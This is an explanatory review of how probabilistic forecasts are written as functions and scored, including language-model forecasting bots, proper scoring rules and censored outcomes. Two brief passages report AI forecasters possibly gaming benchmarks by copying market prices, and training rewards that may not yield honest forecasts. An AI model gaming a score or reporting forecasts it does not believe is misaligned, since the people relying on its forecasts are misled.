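On 2 July, day 183, the function returns 50%. Without it, she would have to update her forecast by hand every week or write a bot to update it every day. With a bot, the platform would have to store 365 separate forecasts, and readers couldn't see in July what she plans to forecast in November.

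Writing the forecast down also exposes what it implies. A straight line looks harmless, but falling from 90% to 83% during an uneventful January makes sense only if she thought there was a 40% chance of a release in that month. (The remaining 60% times 83%, plus the 40%, gives back her original 90%.) By late December, her daily hazard rate is only a ninth of what it was at the start of January. If she really thinks a release is equally likely on any day until it happens, she should write

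```
chance(day) = 1 - 0.10 ^ ((366 - day) / 365)
```

which gives 68% in early July and reaches 10% in mid-December.

A second input can bring in other news. Suppose the platform also has a forecast of whether the company's new data centre will open on time, and she thinks a release is much less likely if it doesn't:

```
chance(day, on_time) =
    (0.90 - 0.80 * (day - 1) / 364) * (0.40 + 0.60 * on_time)
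```

On 2 July, this function returns 44% if the data centre has an 80% chance of opening on time, and 26% if it has a 20% chance. Its output now changes with news she may never read. It is still a conditional forecast, not a causal one, so the company can't use it to work out how much sooner it could release the model by hurrying the builders.

### Many forecasts from one submission

A reader who tries 20 interest rates and 20 unemployment rates in the inflation function for each of the 36 months gets 14,400 distributions from one piece of code. Only 36 of those combinations will occur, one for each month, so nearly all of the distributions will go unscored.

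People can also build on each other's functions. In QURI's example, one function estimates a person's remaining working years and another estimates the average salary by age and profession. A third author can combine them to forecast lifetime earnings without knowing how either works. But any mistakes in the two functions carry over into the new forecast, and that author has to decide whether the two quantities vary together, which can't be determined from either function.

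Submitting functions also makes forecasts easy to pool. In his talk, Gooen combined his own function with a friend's using a third function that evaluates both at each date and mixes the results. The pooled forecast had most of its probability near the top and bottom of the range, which the usual fan-shaped chart did not show.

Some submitted functions let readers see the forecaster's assumptions, and others hide them. The AI Futures Project's model was open enough for titotal to find a bug in it, but QURI would also accept a neural network, whose workings nobody can read. Gooen suggested that teams with slow simulations could export a table of results with a small program to interpolate between the entries. One listener replied that he wants to see how a model works, which such a table hides, so the original simulation would be more useful to him than the scorable version.

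### Squiggle and the partial precedents

Gooen had earlier built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which cells can hold distributions. Its users couldn't write functions, which he called a gigantic limitation. If someone modelled her risk of dying while cycling, another cyclist had to change the model by hand to fit his case.

QURI's *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* describes the replacement, Squiggle, as a free, open-source programming language for probabilistic estimation. In Squiggle, "5 to 20" means a lopsided distribution with a 90% interval from 5 to 20, and users can add or multiply distributions like numbers. One line, `f(t) = normal(t, 3)`, defines a bell curve for every t, centred on t with a standard deviation of 3. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed, tried Squiggle for estimating the value of grants. People can publish their models on the website Squiggle Hub, which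 QURI considers a minimal version of the platform it has in mind.

One experienced user recommends Squiggle for models that take less than ten hours to build, provided that the author is comfortable with code and doesn't need to share the result with many people. The last condition is awkward for a format whose main purpose is sharing. A listener at the 2020 talk had a similar worry, that an attempt at a universal format would only add another format to the many that already existed.

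Some companies already accept models as entries. Kaggle runs competitions in which participants' models make predictions on hidden test data, but those data usually exist before the competition starts. Numerai, a hedge fund, holds weekly tournaments that score trading models on live market data, but these cover only financial markets. According to QURI, as of 2024 no general-purpose platform let people submit functions to answer questions about the future. Metaculus's bots come closest, but they submit finished forecasts rather than functions. Metaculus (2026) doesn't require bots to update their forecasts in its main tournaments, though it does in a smaller one called Market Pulse.

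### Can people write their views as code?

Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, welcomed the proposal but doubted that many forecasters could use it. He argued that most of them reason intuitively, and that their view of the particular case matters more than the regular trends that look like functions. Even skilled programmers, he said, would find it hard to turn that reasoning into a function.

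He gave the example of forecasting life expectancy by country. His view might be that the trend of the last 20 years will continue until about 2030, when a cure for cancer adds three years in rich countries, followed two years later by an extra year and a half in poor ones. He could write this as a fairly complicated function, but he thought the sentence described his view better.

Gooen replied that nobody can score the sentence, because it leaves out how likely the cure is and how uncertain its date and effect are. If Schwarz thinks there is a 30% chance of a cure by 2035, his average forecast for a rich country rises by 0.9 years, but the distribution has two humps, one on the old trend and a smaller one three years above it. He would have to specify all this before anyone could check his forecast. Forecasters already have to give the same kind of precision on a platform where they enter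 "85%" instead of "I'm really sure."

Gooen also thought that such jumps are rare, and that a straight line or an exponential with suitably wide uncertainty would give about 90% of the benefit. A forecaster who covers a hundred cases with three times the effort that one case takes shouldn't expect to match a specialist on each, but her forecasts can be less sharp and still be well calibrated.

This works well for life expectancy in most countries over the next decade. It works less well for long-range forecasts that depend on AI, because people disagree mostly about the possible jump. A smooth trend with a wide band would put GDP in 2045 somewhere in the middle, but many forecasters expect either roughly ordinary growth or growth far outside the historical range.

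Language models have largely removed the difficulty of writing the code. Gooen put a modified version of Schwarz's example into an AI tool that writes Squiggle and got a usable, if imperfect, function. The forecaster still has to check the function, because the tool fills in every number she left out and readers will assume those numbers are hers.

### Scoring the language model instead

Gooen later became less keen on the idea because of language models. He now expects people to ask a model for a forecast when they need one, and the model to do most of the work on the spot. In that case, knowing how good the whole model is matters more than scoring any function it might write. He still thinks functions could be a decent output format for a model.

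The two ideas overlap, because a language model also takes a question with any inputs and returns a forecast. QURI had already listed functions that call language models among the features a platform might offer. But asking a model 14,400 times is slow and expensive, and its answers can contradict each other. Unlike a fixed function that returns a proper cumulative curve, a model might give a higher chance of AGI by 2035 in one conversation than by 2040 in the next.

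Metaculus' *FutureEval* already rates whole models. Metaculus runs the major ones with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and ranks them as the questions resolve. Developers can also enter their own bots in tournaments, where they add searches, repeated runs and rules for combining the results. These additions make a large difference. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus' own simple bots finished in the top ten, and only one finished in the top twenty. A rating of the bare model therefore covers only part of what a user needs to know about a forecasting system built on it.

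An AI could also score well on some forecasting questions by copying market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that the best AI forecasters are probably level with elite human ones on its benchmark. But some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price, and *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, while none demonstrably beat it. Copying wouldn't work for most of the functions on QURI's wish list, because they have no market prices. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tests models without relying on a market, by comparing their distributions with those a statistician would get from a small sample of real data.

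### How good are the distributions?

If people are to rely on a model instead of a function, the model needs to produce good distributions as well as good yes-or-no forecasts. Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros), and the bots' results improved quickly. The table gives the bot team's average score per question, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

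| Type of question | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |

Numeric questions, which require a whole distribution, were once a clear weakness for the bots but became the only type on which they came out ahead. But there were only 21 of them in spring 2026, and Metaculus warns against putting much weight on the breakdown by question type. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives an overall score of −0.26 for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

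Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also changed his mind during this period. In 2025 he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.)

Tests of single models have given less favorable results. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numeric questions with answers dating from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from the preceding months. Intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the truth 79% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, did so 62% of the time. The models' intervals are therefore too narrow, as people's usually are.

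The figures for real forecasting may be lower. One sample question is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 Air India crash, but newspapers had reported the final total of 260 by the end of that June. A model that finds the right article can give a very narrow interval and be correct.

The models did worst on large quantities. Most models' ranges contained the true answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. This is a bad sign for forecasts of computing power or investment in AI, which involve very large numbers that can change by factors of ten.

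The wording of the request affected the models' calibration, as it does with people. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the true value 75% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, and 68% when it named no level. The models widened their intervals when asked for 95%, but not by enough. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, whereas GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have released several since, so the gap between stated confidence and actual coverage is probably smaller now.

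Pooling may explain part of the difference between these results and the tournament. Metaculus forms a team's numeric forecast by averaging its members' distributions, which widens the forecast and helps offset their overconfidence. Single bots are still weaker than the team. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, though only four did by summer. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1, so adding bots indiscriminately doesn't help.

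The better bots also do some of what QURI wanted a function to do. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, builds each cumulative curve from percentiles and adds spikes where one exact value is especially likely. The best open-source entry draws a smooth curve through its percentiles.

Some developers don't let the language model choose the spread. In *LEAP* (2026), a method unrelated to the expert panel of that name, the model reads each piece of evidence and gives a central estimate, while a fixed table sets the uncertainty according to the kind of evidence. People can check the table, which they couldn't do with a confidence level the model made up. When past data supply a reliable starting distribution, the method also discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from that distribution's centre, because the model has probably mixed up units or recalled an old value.

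Training could improve the spread directly. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest rewarding models with a score that favours honest intervals. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on how events turned out, but warns that such a reward doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training procedure can change the incentives the score was meant to create.

All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. A good record on next quarter's car deliveries is little evidence of how accurate a model's 90% date for AGI is, and the model will probably be out of service long before anyone can check that date. If the model writes its forecast as a function, a platform can store the code and still run and score it in 2040.

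## How is a distribution scored?

A platform that runs a stored forecast in 2040 still has to compare the result with what happened and turn the comparison into a number. This is hard even when the forecast is a single value. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a very volatile asset and three people who forecast its price every day. The statistician knew the process behind the price and always gave its true mean. The optimist always said 5, and the pessimist always said 0.05. These were their average errors over 100,000 forecasts:

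| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each of them comes first on one measure, although only the statistician has any relevant knowledge. This happens because giving the mean minimizes expected squared error, while giving the median minimizes expected absolute error. The price distribution is so lopsided that its median is less than half its mean, so the statistician was giving the wrong summary for absolute error. If she gives the median instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86 and she easily beats the pessimist.

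The best single guess at the year of AGI depends on how the guess is scored. On Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve, the best answer is December 2030 if he loses a point for every year he is off, and 2028 if he scores only for naming the exact year. Gneiting therefore says the person asking should either announce the score beforehand or name the summary they want, such as the median. But for some summaries, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, no score rewards an honest answer, so naming the summary isn't enough.

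### Why the score has to be proper

Asking for the whole distribution avoids having to choose a summary statistic, but a poorly chosen scoring rule can still reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible dates of an event into five equal periods and believes their probabilities are 5%, 10%, 70%, 10% and 5%. Her score is the probability she reported for the period in which the event happens. If she reports her beliefs, her expected score is 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.70² + 0.10² + 0.05², or about 0.52, but it rises to 0.70 if she claims to be certain of the third period.

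A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecast P when the outcome is y, so that lower is better. The rule is proper if, for every belief Q and every other forecast P,

E[S(Q, y)] ≤ E[S(P, y)], where y is drawn from Q.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution Q can't expect a better score by reporting something else. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

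Improper scores also mislead honest forecasters. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. They turned each forecast into a bell curve and looked for the width that gave the best average score. The real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested, so the curves needed to be wider than that spread. Under four proper scores, the best width was 1.6 to 2.4 times the spread. When the score was simply the probability density the forecast gave to the observed pressure, the best width was 0.05 times the spread, which leaves almost no uncertainty.

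### Does a near miss count?

The two best-known proper scores for distributions treat near misses differently. The logarithmic score, or log score, is

−ln p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, or the density if the quantity is continuous. Each halving of that probability adds 0.69 to the penalty, and a probability of zero makes it infinite.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative curve. Someone who knew the date y in advance would draw a curve that stays at 0 until y and then jumps to 1. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps between that step and the forecaster's curve:

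CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is the step. For a forecast over a few periods, the integral becomes a sum, the ranked probability score.

Forecaster A is the one described above, and forecaster B gives each of the five periods 20%. A's cumulative probabilities are 5%, 15%, 85%, 95% and 100%. If the event falls in the third period, the perfect curve is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and A's score is 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0 = 0.05.

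| Event falls in | A, log score | B, log score | A, ranked score | B, ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third period | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Fourth period | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fifth period | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.20 |

In each row, the same forecaster does better on both scores. The scores can differ, however, as a forecaster C who gives 70%, 10%, 5%, 10% and 5% shows. If the event falls in the fourth period, A and C have the same log score, 2.30, because both gave that period 10%. Their ranked scores are 0.75 for A and 1.86 for C, because only the ranked score depends on how close the rest of the probability was to the right period. A's most likely period was next to it, while C's was three periods away.

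Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her real beliefs. A expects a ranked score of 0.35 if she does this, 0.40 if she claims to be certain of the third period, and 0.52 if she copies B.

When the forecast is a single date, the CRPS is the absolute error in years. A forecast of "2030" scores 6 if the event happens in 2036, and this score can be compared directly with the CRPS, also in years, of a whole distribution.

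*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives a case where a forecast should get credit for being closer to the true value. Two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed have averages of 60 and 80, and the true number is 190. The log score slightly favours the first forecast, because it is wider and gives 190 a little more probability. A score that approximates the CRPS, where lower is better, favours the second, which scores 88 against 104 for the first. A hospital that had prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful even though both were badly wrong.

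Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for the log score because the CRPS is always best when the outcome equals the forecaster's median, even if she thought that outcome impossible. Suppose a forecaster spreads half her probability for AGI's arrival evenly from January 2026 to January 2030 and the other half evenly from January 2058 to January 2062. Her CRPS, where lower is better, is 8.2 years if AGI arrives in January 2028, in the middle of her first range, but 7.7 years if it arrives in 2045, which she had ruled out. Her log score for 2045 would be infinitely bad.

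The two scores can also rank the same errors differently. In another of Du's examples, outcomes follow a bell curve, and one forecaster's curves are too wide while another's are too narrow by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the narrow forecaster loses two and a half times as much as the wide one on the log score, relative to a perfect forecaster, but only half as much on the CRPS. Du points out that this is not a general rule, but people's ranges are usually too narrow, so a tournament that used only the CRPS might penalize their most common mistake rather lightly.

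According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, and the only remedy is to choose a score that suits the purpose. For timelines, the CRPS seems reasonable if being twenty years off is much worse than being one year off. The log score is better for finding out which forecasters give unlikely dates enough probability.

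### Scoring a few quantiles

The log score needs a density, and many forecasters give only a few quantiles. An analyst could fit a curve through them, but she would then be scoring her own choice of curve along with the forecast. The quantile loss avoids this. If a forecaster gives q as her quantile for probability τ and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

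For a 90% date, each year by which the event comes later costs 0.9, and each year by which it comes earlier costs 0.1. A forecaster minimizes her expected loss by giving the date that she thinks has a 90% chance of being late enough. (The planner with fixed yearly costs for being early or late was solving the same problem.)

Epidemic forecasters combine these losses into the weighted interval score (WIS). They start with a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

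IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The first term penalizes vagueness and the second penalizes misses, more heavily when the forecaster claimed more confidence. With a median m and K such intervals,

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½).

The WIS equals twice the average quantile loss over the median and all the interval ends, and with many evenly spaced intervals it approximates the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States asked teams for a median and 11 intervals, with coverage from 10% to 98%. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the field's de facto standard.

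AI forecasters could use the formula too. The table applies it, with one 80% interval, to the 10%, 50% and 90% dates that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave for Automated Coder in August 2026. The scores are in years.

| If Automated Coder arrives in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| January 2040 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| January 2060 | 30.8 | 18.5 | 12.9 |

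January 2029 is exactly Halstead's median, but Kokotajlo would still beat him on that date, because Halstead pays for an interval 23 years wide. Halstead has no reason to shorten it, though. If he really sees a 10% chance of a date after 2050, an earlier 90% date would raise his expected loss. Each forecaster wins one row, so one arrival date would be weak evidence about which of them forecasts best. (The dates also assume that nobody slows AI down, and a slowdown would make it hard to score them at all.)

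As the bottom row shows, when scores are in years, a single miss of thirty years can outweigh dozens of good short-range forecasts in an average. Bracher and colleagues note that the longest horizons can also dominate average scores for epidemic forecasts, and suggest reporting each horizon separately.

### Where do the outcomes fall?

An average score ranks forecasters but doesn't show what each one is getting wrong. To find out, an analyst can look up where each outcome fell on the forecaster's cumulative curve:

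p = F(y).

If the event happens on the date by which the forecaster gave it a 30% chance, p is 0.3. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's p values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call p the probability integral transform (PIT) and check the spread with a histogram. Cooke's test with seed questions is a cruder version of this check, with four unequal bins.

A U-shaped histogram means that too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the distributions are probably too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide, and a slope from one side to the other suggests that the forecasts are biased. For example, people who keep expecting AI milestones too late will have too many values near 0.

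A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a weather-like quantity whose average changes from one occasion to the next. One forecaster knows the current average, while another ignores it and gives the long-run distribution every time. Both have flat histograms, and about 90% of outcomes fall inside each one's 90% intervals. But the first forecaster's intervals are narrower (3.29 units wide against 4.65), and its CRPS is better (0.56 against 0.78). Two more forecasters had the wrong distribution on every occasion, but their histograms also looked flat because the errors cancelled out.

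Gneiting and colleagues argue that a forecaster should maximize "sharpness subject to calibration", meaning that the most concentrated distributions are best among those that fit the outcomes. The calibration condition matters because a bad method can still produce narrow intervals with the right coverage. In one of Gneiting and Raftery's simulations, a method for 95% intervals has almost exactly the right coverage and is narrower on average than the ideal method (3.79 against 4.00), but only because it shrinks the interval to a single point whenever the uncertainty is greatest. The interval score, for which lower is better, penalizes this method, giving it 10.64 against 9.55 for the ideal method.

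*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes a much stricter standard, auto-calibration, which requires that whenever someone gives a particular forecast, the outcomes follow that distribution. For yes-or-no questions this is easy to check, because an analyst can collect all the 70% forecasts and see whether 70% of the events happened. But few people give exactly the same curve twice, so analysts have to combine several weaker checks. Even a PIT histogram needs a lot of data. With a dozen resolved questions, a ten-bar histogram has about one value per bar, which is far too few to show a shape.

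### How Metaculus scores numeric and date questions

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score. Metaculus gives as its reason that it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. For a numeric or date question, the score is

ln f(y),

where f is the forecaster's density and higher is better. Metaculus scales the density to the question's range, so a flat forecast across the range has a height of about 1 and scores about 0.

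Suppose a date question covers 50 years, from 2027 to the end of 2076, and a forecaster spreads 30% of her probability evenly over 2030–2034. Those five years are a tenth of the range, so her density there is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. If the event happens in 2032, she scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If she had put only 1% on those years, her density would be 0.1 and her score about −2.3.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density, so the worst score inside the range is ln 0.01, about −4.6, instead of minus infinity. It also limits how high a density can go, to about 35. FluSight, an American flu forecasting contest, tried to avoid infinite penalties by cutting off the score at −10, which made the score improper. Metaculus limits the forecasts instead, so forecasters whose beliefs fit within the limits still get their best expected score by reporting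 those beliefs.

When the outcome falls beyond either end of the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been whether that would happen. A forecaster who left 25% for dates after 2076 gets ln 0.25, or −1.4, if the event hasn't happened by then. She gets the same score whether she had 2080 or "never" in mind, so the end of the range determines which part of her belief goes untested.

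Metaculus publishes two versions of the log score. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat distribution and ranges from −230 to +183 for continuous questions. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so forecasters don't gain by choosing easy questions.

Both are averages over the whole time the question was due to stay open. If the event happens early, Metaculus counts the remaining time as zeros, which can make a correct forecaster's score look small. The zeros keep the score proper, meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening exactly one year into a ten-year question, and otherwise won't happen at all. Without the zeros, the first year's forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened and a tenth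 of it if not, so a forecaster who knew these odds would do best to report 91% for that year. With the zeros, the first year counts for a tenth in both cases, and her best forecast is 50%.

### A function with many inputs

To score a function, a platform picks test points x₁, x₂, … from the permitted inputs, runs the function at each, and averages the scores:

Σ w(xᵢ) × S(P(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where P(xᵢ) is the distribution that the function returns, yᵢ is the outcome and the weights w add up to 1. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, with a strictly proper score and inputs drawn at random, a forecaster gets the best expected average only by returning the right distribution for every input. But "every" means every input that has some chance of being drawn. Anywhere else, her function can return nonsense without losing a point.

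The weights also decide which of two imperfect functions wins. Suppose two functions forecast life expectancy, and their average CRPS in years is as follows:

| Function | Rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first function scores better if rich countries have more than about 62% of the weight, and the second scores better if they have less. A pension fund with nearly all its customers in rich countries would want the first, and a global health charity would probably want the second. An organiser who gives every country the same weight is also making a choice, which favours the second function because most countries aren't rich.

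The choice of units can also give some parts of the function more weight than others. If the function forecasts the number of deaths and the platform averages the raw CRPS, a small percentage error for India will affect the average far more than a huge one for Iceland. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) offers a way to standardize scores that keeps them proper. Skill scores, the more familiar fix, measure the improvement over a simple reference forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper. The log score is less affected by this problem because changing the units doesn't change how it ranks forecasts.

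An organiser can also use weights deliberately. Gneiting and Raftery describe a version of the CRPS that gives some values of x more weight than others inside the integral. A government that mostly needs to know whether AGI will come before 2035 could put most of the weight on the years before then, which would give forecasters good reason to work hardest on that part of the curve. The organiser has to fix the weights before anyone knows the outcome, for the same reason that Metaculus fixes the weight of each day.

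A platform should probably publish the rule for drawing test points but not the points themselves, because a forecaster who knows the points can work on those cases by hand and neglect the rest of the function. A large number of points may also be less informative than it looks. If a pandemic lowers life expectancy everywhere in the same year, 200 countries provide something closer to one test than to 200. Metaculus tournaments give less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others, and a platform that scores functions would have to do this much more often.

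## How can a curve be scored when the outcome is missing?

Every proper score compares a forecast with what happened, but forecasts of AI timelines and intervention effects often have no settled outcome. AGI may not have arrived yet, people may disagree about whether it has, or the forecast may describe the effects of a law that nobody passed. An analyst can still test part of the forecast in each situation, but she needs different methods.

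### When the event has not happened yet

Statisticians call an outcome right-censored if they know only that it lies beyond some date. Medical researchers face this constantly, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. If an event has not happened by date c, an analyst can score the curve on the probability it gave to "not by c":

−ln(1 − F(c)).

Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gave 10%. If the date passes without AGI, they had given 70% and 90% to what happened. The ratio of those probabilities is only 1.29, so someone who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should now give the second one's curve a weight of 56%. It would take nine or ten independent milestones like this to bring the ratio to 10, and AI milestones are far from independent. AGI arriving by the date would be more informative, favouring the first forecaster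 by 3 to 1.

The August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland show how slowly this evidence builds up. If it hasn't arrived by November 2027, Kokotajlo's median, his curve will have given that outcome 50% and Lifland's about 84% (interpolating linearly between their published dates), a ratio of 1.7. If it still hasn't arrived by April 2030, the ratio would be about 5. But Halstead's and Lifland's curves would both have given about even odds to no arrival by then, so that outcome couldn't separate them, although their 90% dates are twenty years apart.

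An analyst can score a forecast curve at a fixed date by counting events that have not happened by then as "not yet", rather than leaving them out. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows why leaving them out fails, using simulated failure times for 10,000 products. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly, while a second had the same information but expected failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster had the better average CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). Scoring all the products at six months, with survivors counted as "not yet", put the first forecaster ahead, 0.23 to 0.28. Judging AI forecasters only by the milestones AI has already reached makes the same mistake, because people who expect everything early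 will look best.

Even scores designed for censored data can reward dishonesty. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed the survival-CRPS and described it as proper, but Rindt, Hu and colleagues proved that it isn't in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). If the event happens before the deadline, this score penalizes any probability the forecaster placed after the deadline. If the event doesn't happen by then, the score ignores that probability. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by claiming that the event is certain by the deadline, even if she thinks it has a 30% chance. In one example, a false distribution scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9, where lower is better. Rindt and colleagues also proved that the log score for censored data is proper.

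The CRPS needs only a small repair, which is to stop the comparison at the deadline:

∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds, taken from 0 to c.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method. The analyst censors the forecast in the same way as the outcome, by combining all the probability after the censoring time c, and then applies an ordinary proper score. The combined probability includes the chance that AGI never arrives, so that possibility needs no special treatment.

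The score ignores how the forecaster spread her probability over dates after the cut-off, as with dates beyond the end of a Metaculus question, so forecasts with medians of 2035 and 2060 can get the same score at the end of 2027. Taggart and his co-authors prove that no score can reward a forecaster for honestly reporting a mean date under a fixed cut-off, because two curves can match up to the cut-off and still have means decades apart.

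A fixed closing date avoids some problems that medical statisticians face. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that the most widely used versions of the Brier score for survival data can favour forecasts that put events too early. The bias arises when some cases never have the event and their observation never formally ends. By their formula, it disappears if observation of every case eventually ends.

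When observation can end at any time, most methods also assume that the end of observation carries no information about the event. This is probably true when a forecasting platform runs out of money. The assumption fails badly for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe might leave nobody to record it.

### When people disagree about whether it happened

In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22% of AI researchers said AGI already existed, and most of the others expected it in the future. A platform that had asked forecasters for the date of AGI would now have trouble scoring their answers.

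Platforms can try to prevent such disputes by writing detailed rules, or by stating the purpose of a question and naming a judge. Detailed rules are more predictable, but they can fail to capture what the reader wanted to know. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, gives the example of a question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020 that ends up measuring how quickly governments rolled out tests. Its author recommends following the question's intention only where the wording is ambiguous. One reader replied that uncertainty about how a question will resolve can do more harm than an occasional wrong resolution.

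The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament used both approaches. Its question on "advanced AI" listed four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For AGI, the question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

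Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the answers depended heavily on how advanced AI was defined. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and they gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which described AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

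If a question may never resolve, organisers can pay forecasters for agreeing with other well-informed people. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may end at random after each forecast. It then pays all but a few participants by how close they came to the final forecast, whose author has seen all the earlier ones and should know the most. These methods give people a reason to share what they know, but they can't penalise a mistake that everyone makes.

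### Scoring the same people on nearer questions

A proxy question is about a measurable step on the way to the milestone, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. The idea is to score forecasters on these questions and use the results to decide how far to trust their long-range curves.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

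| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is probably closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between 2 and 4.

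The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't slow to believe in all new technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a program that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change.

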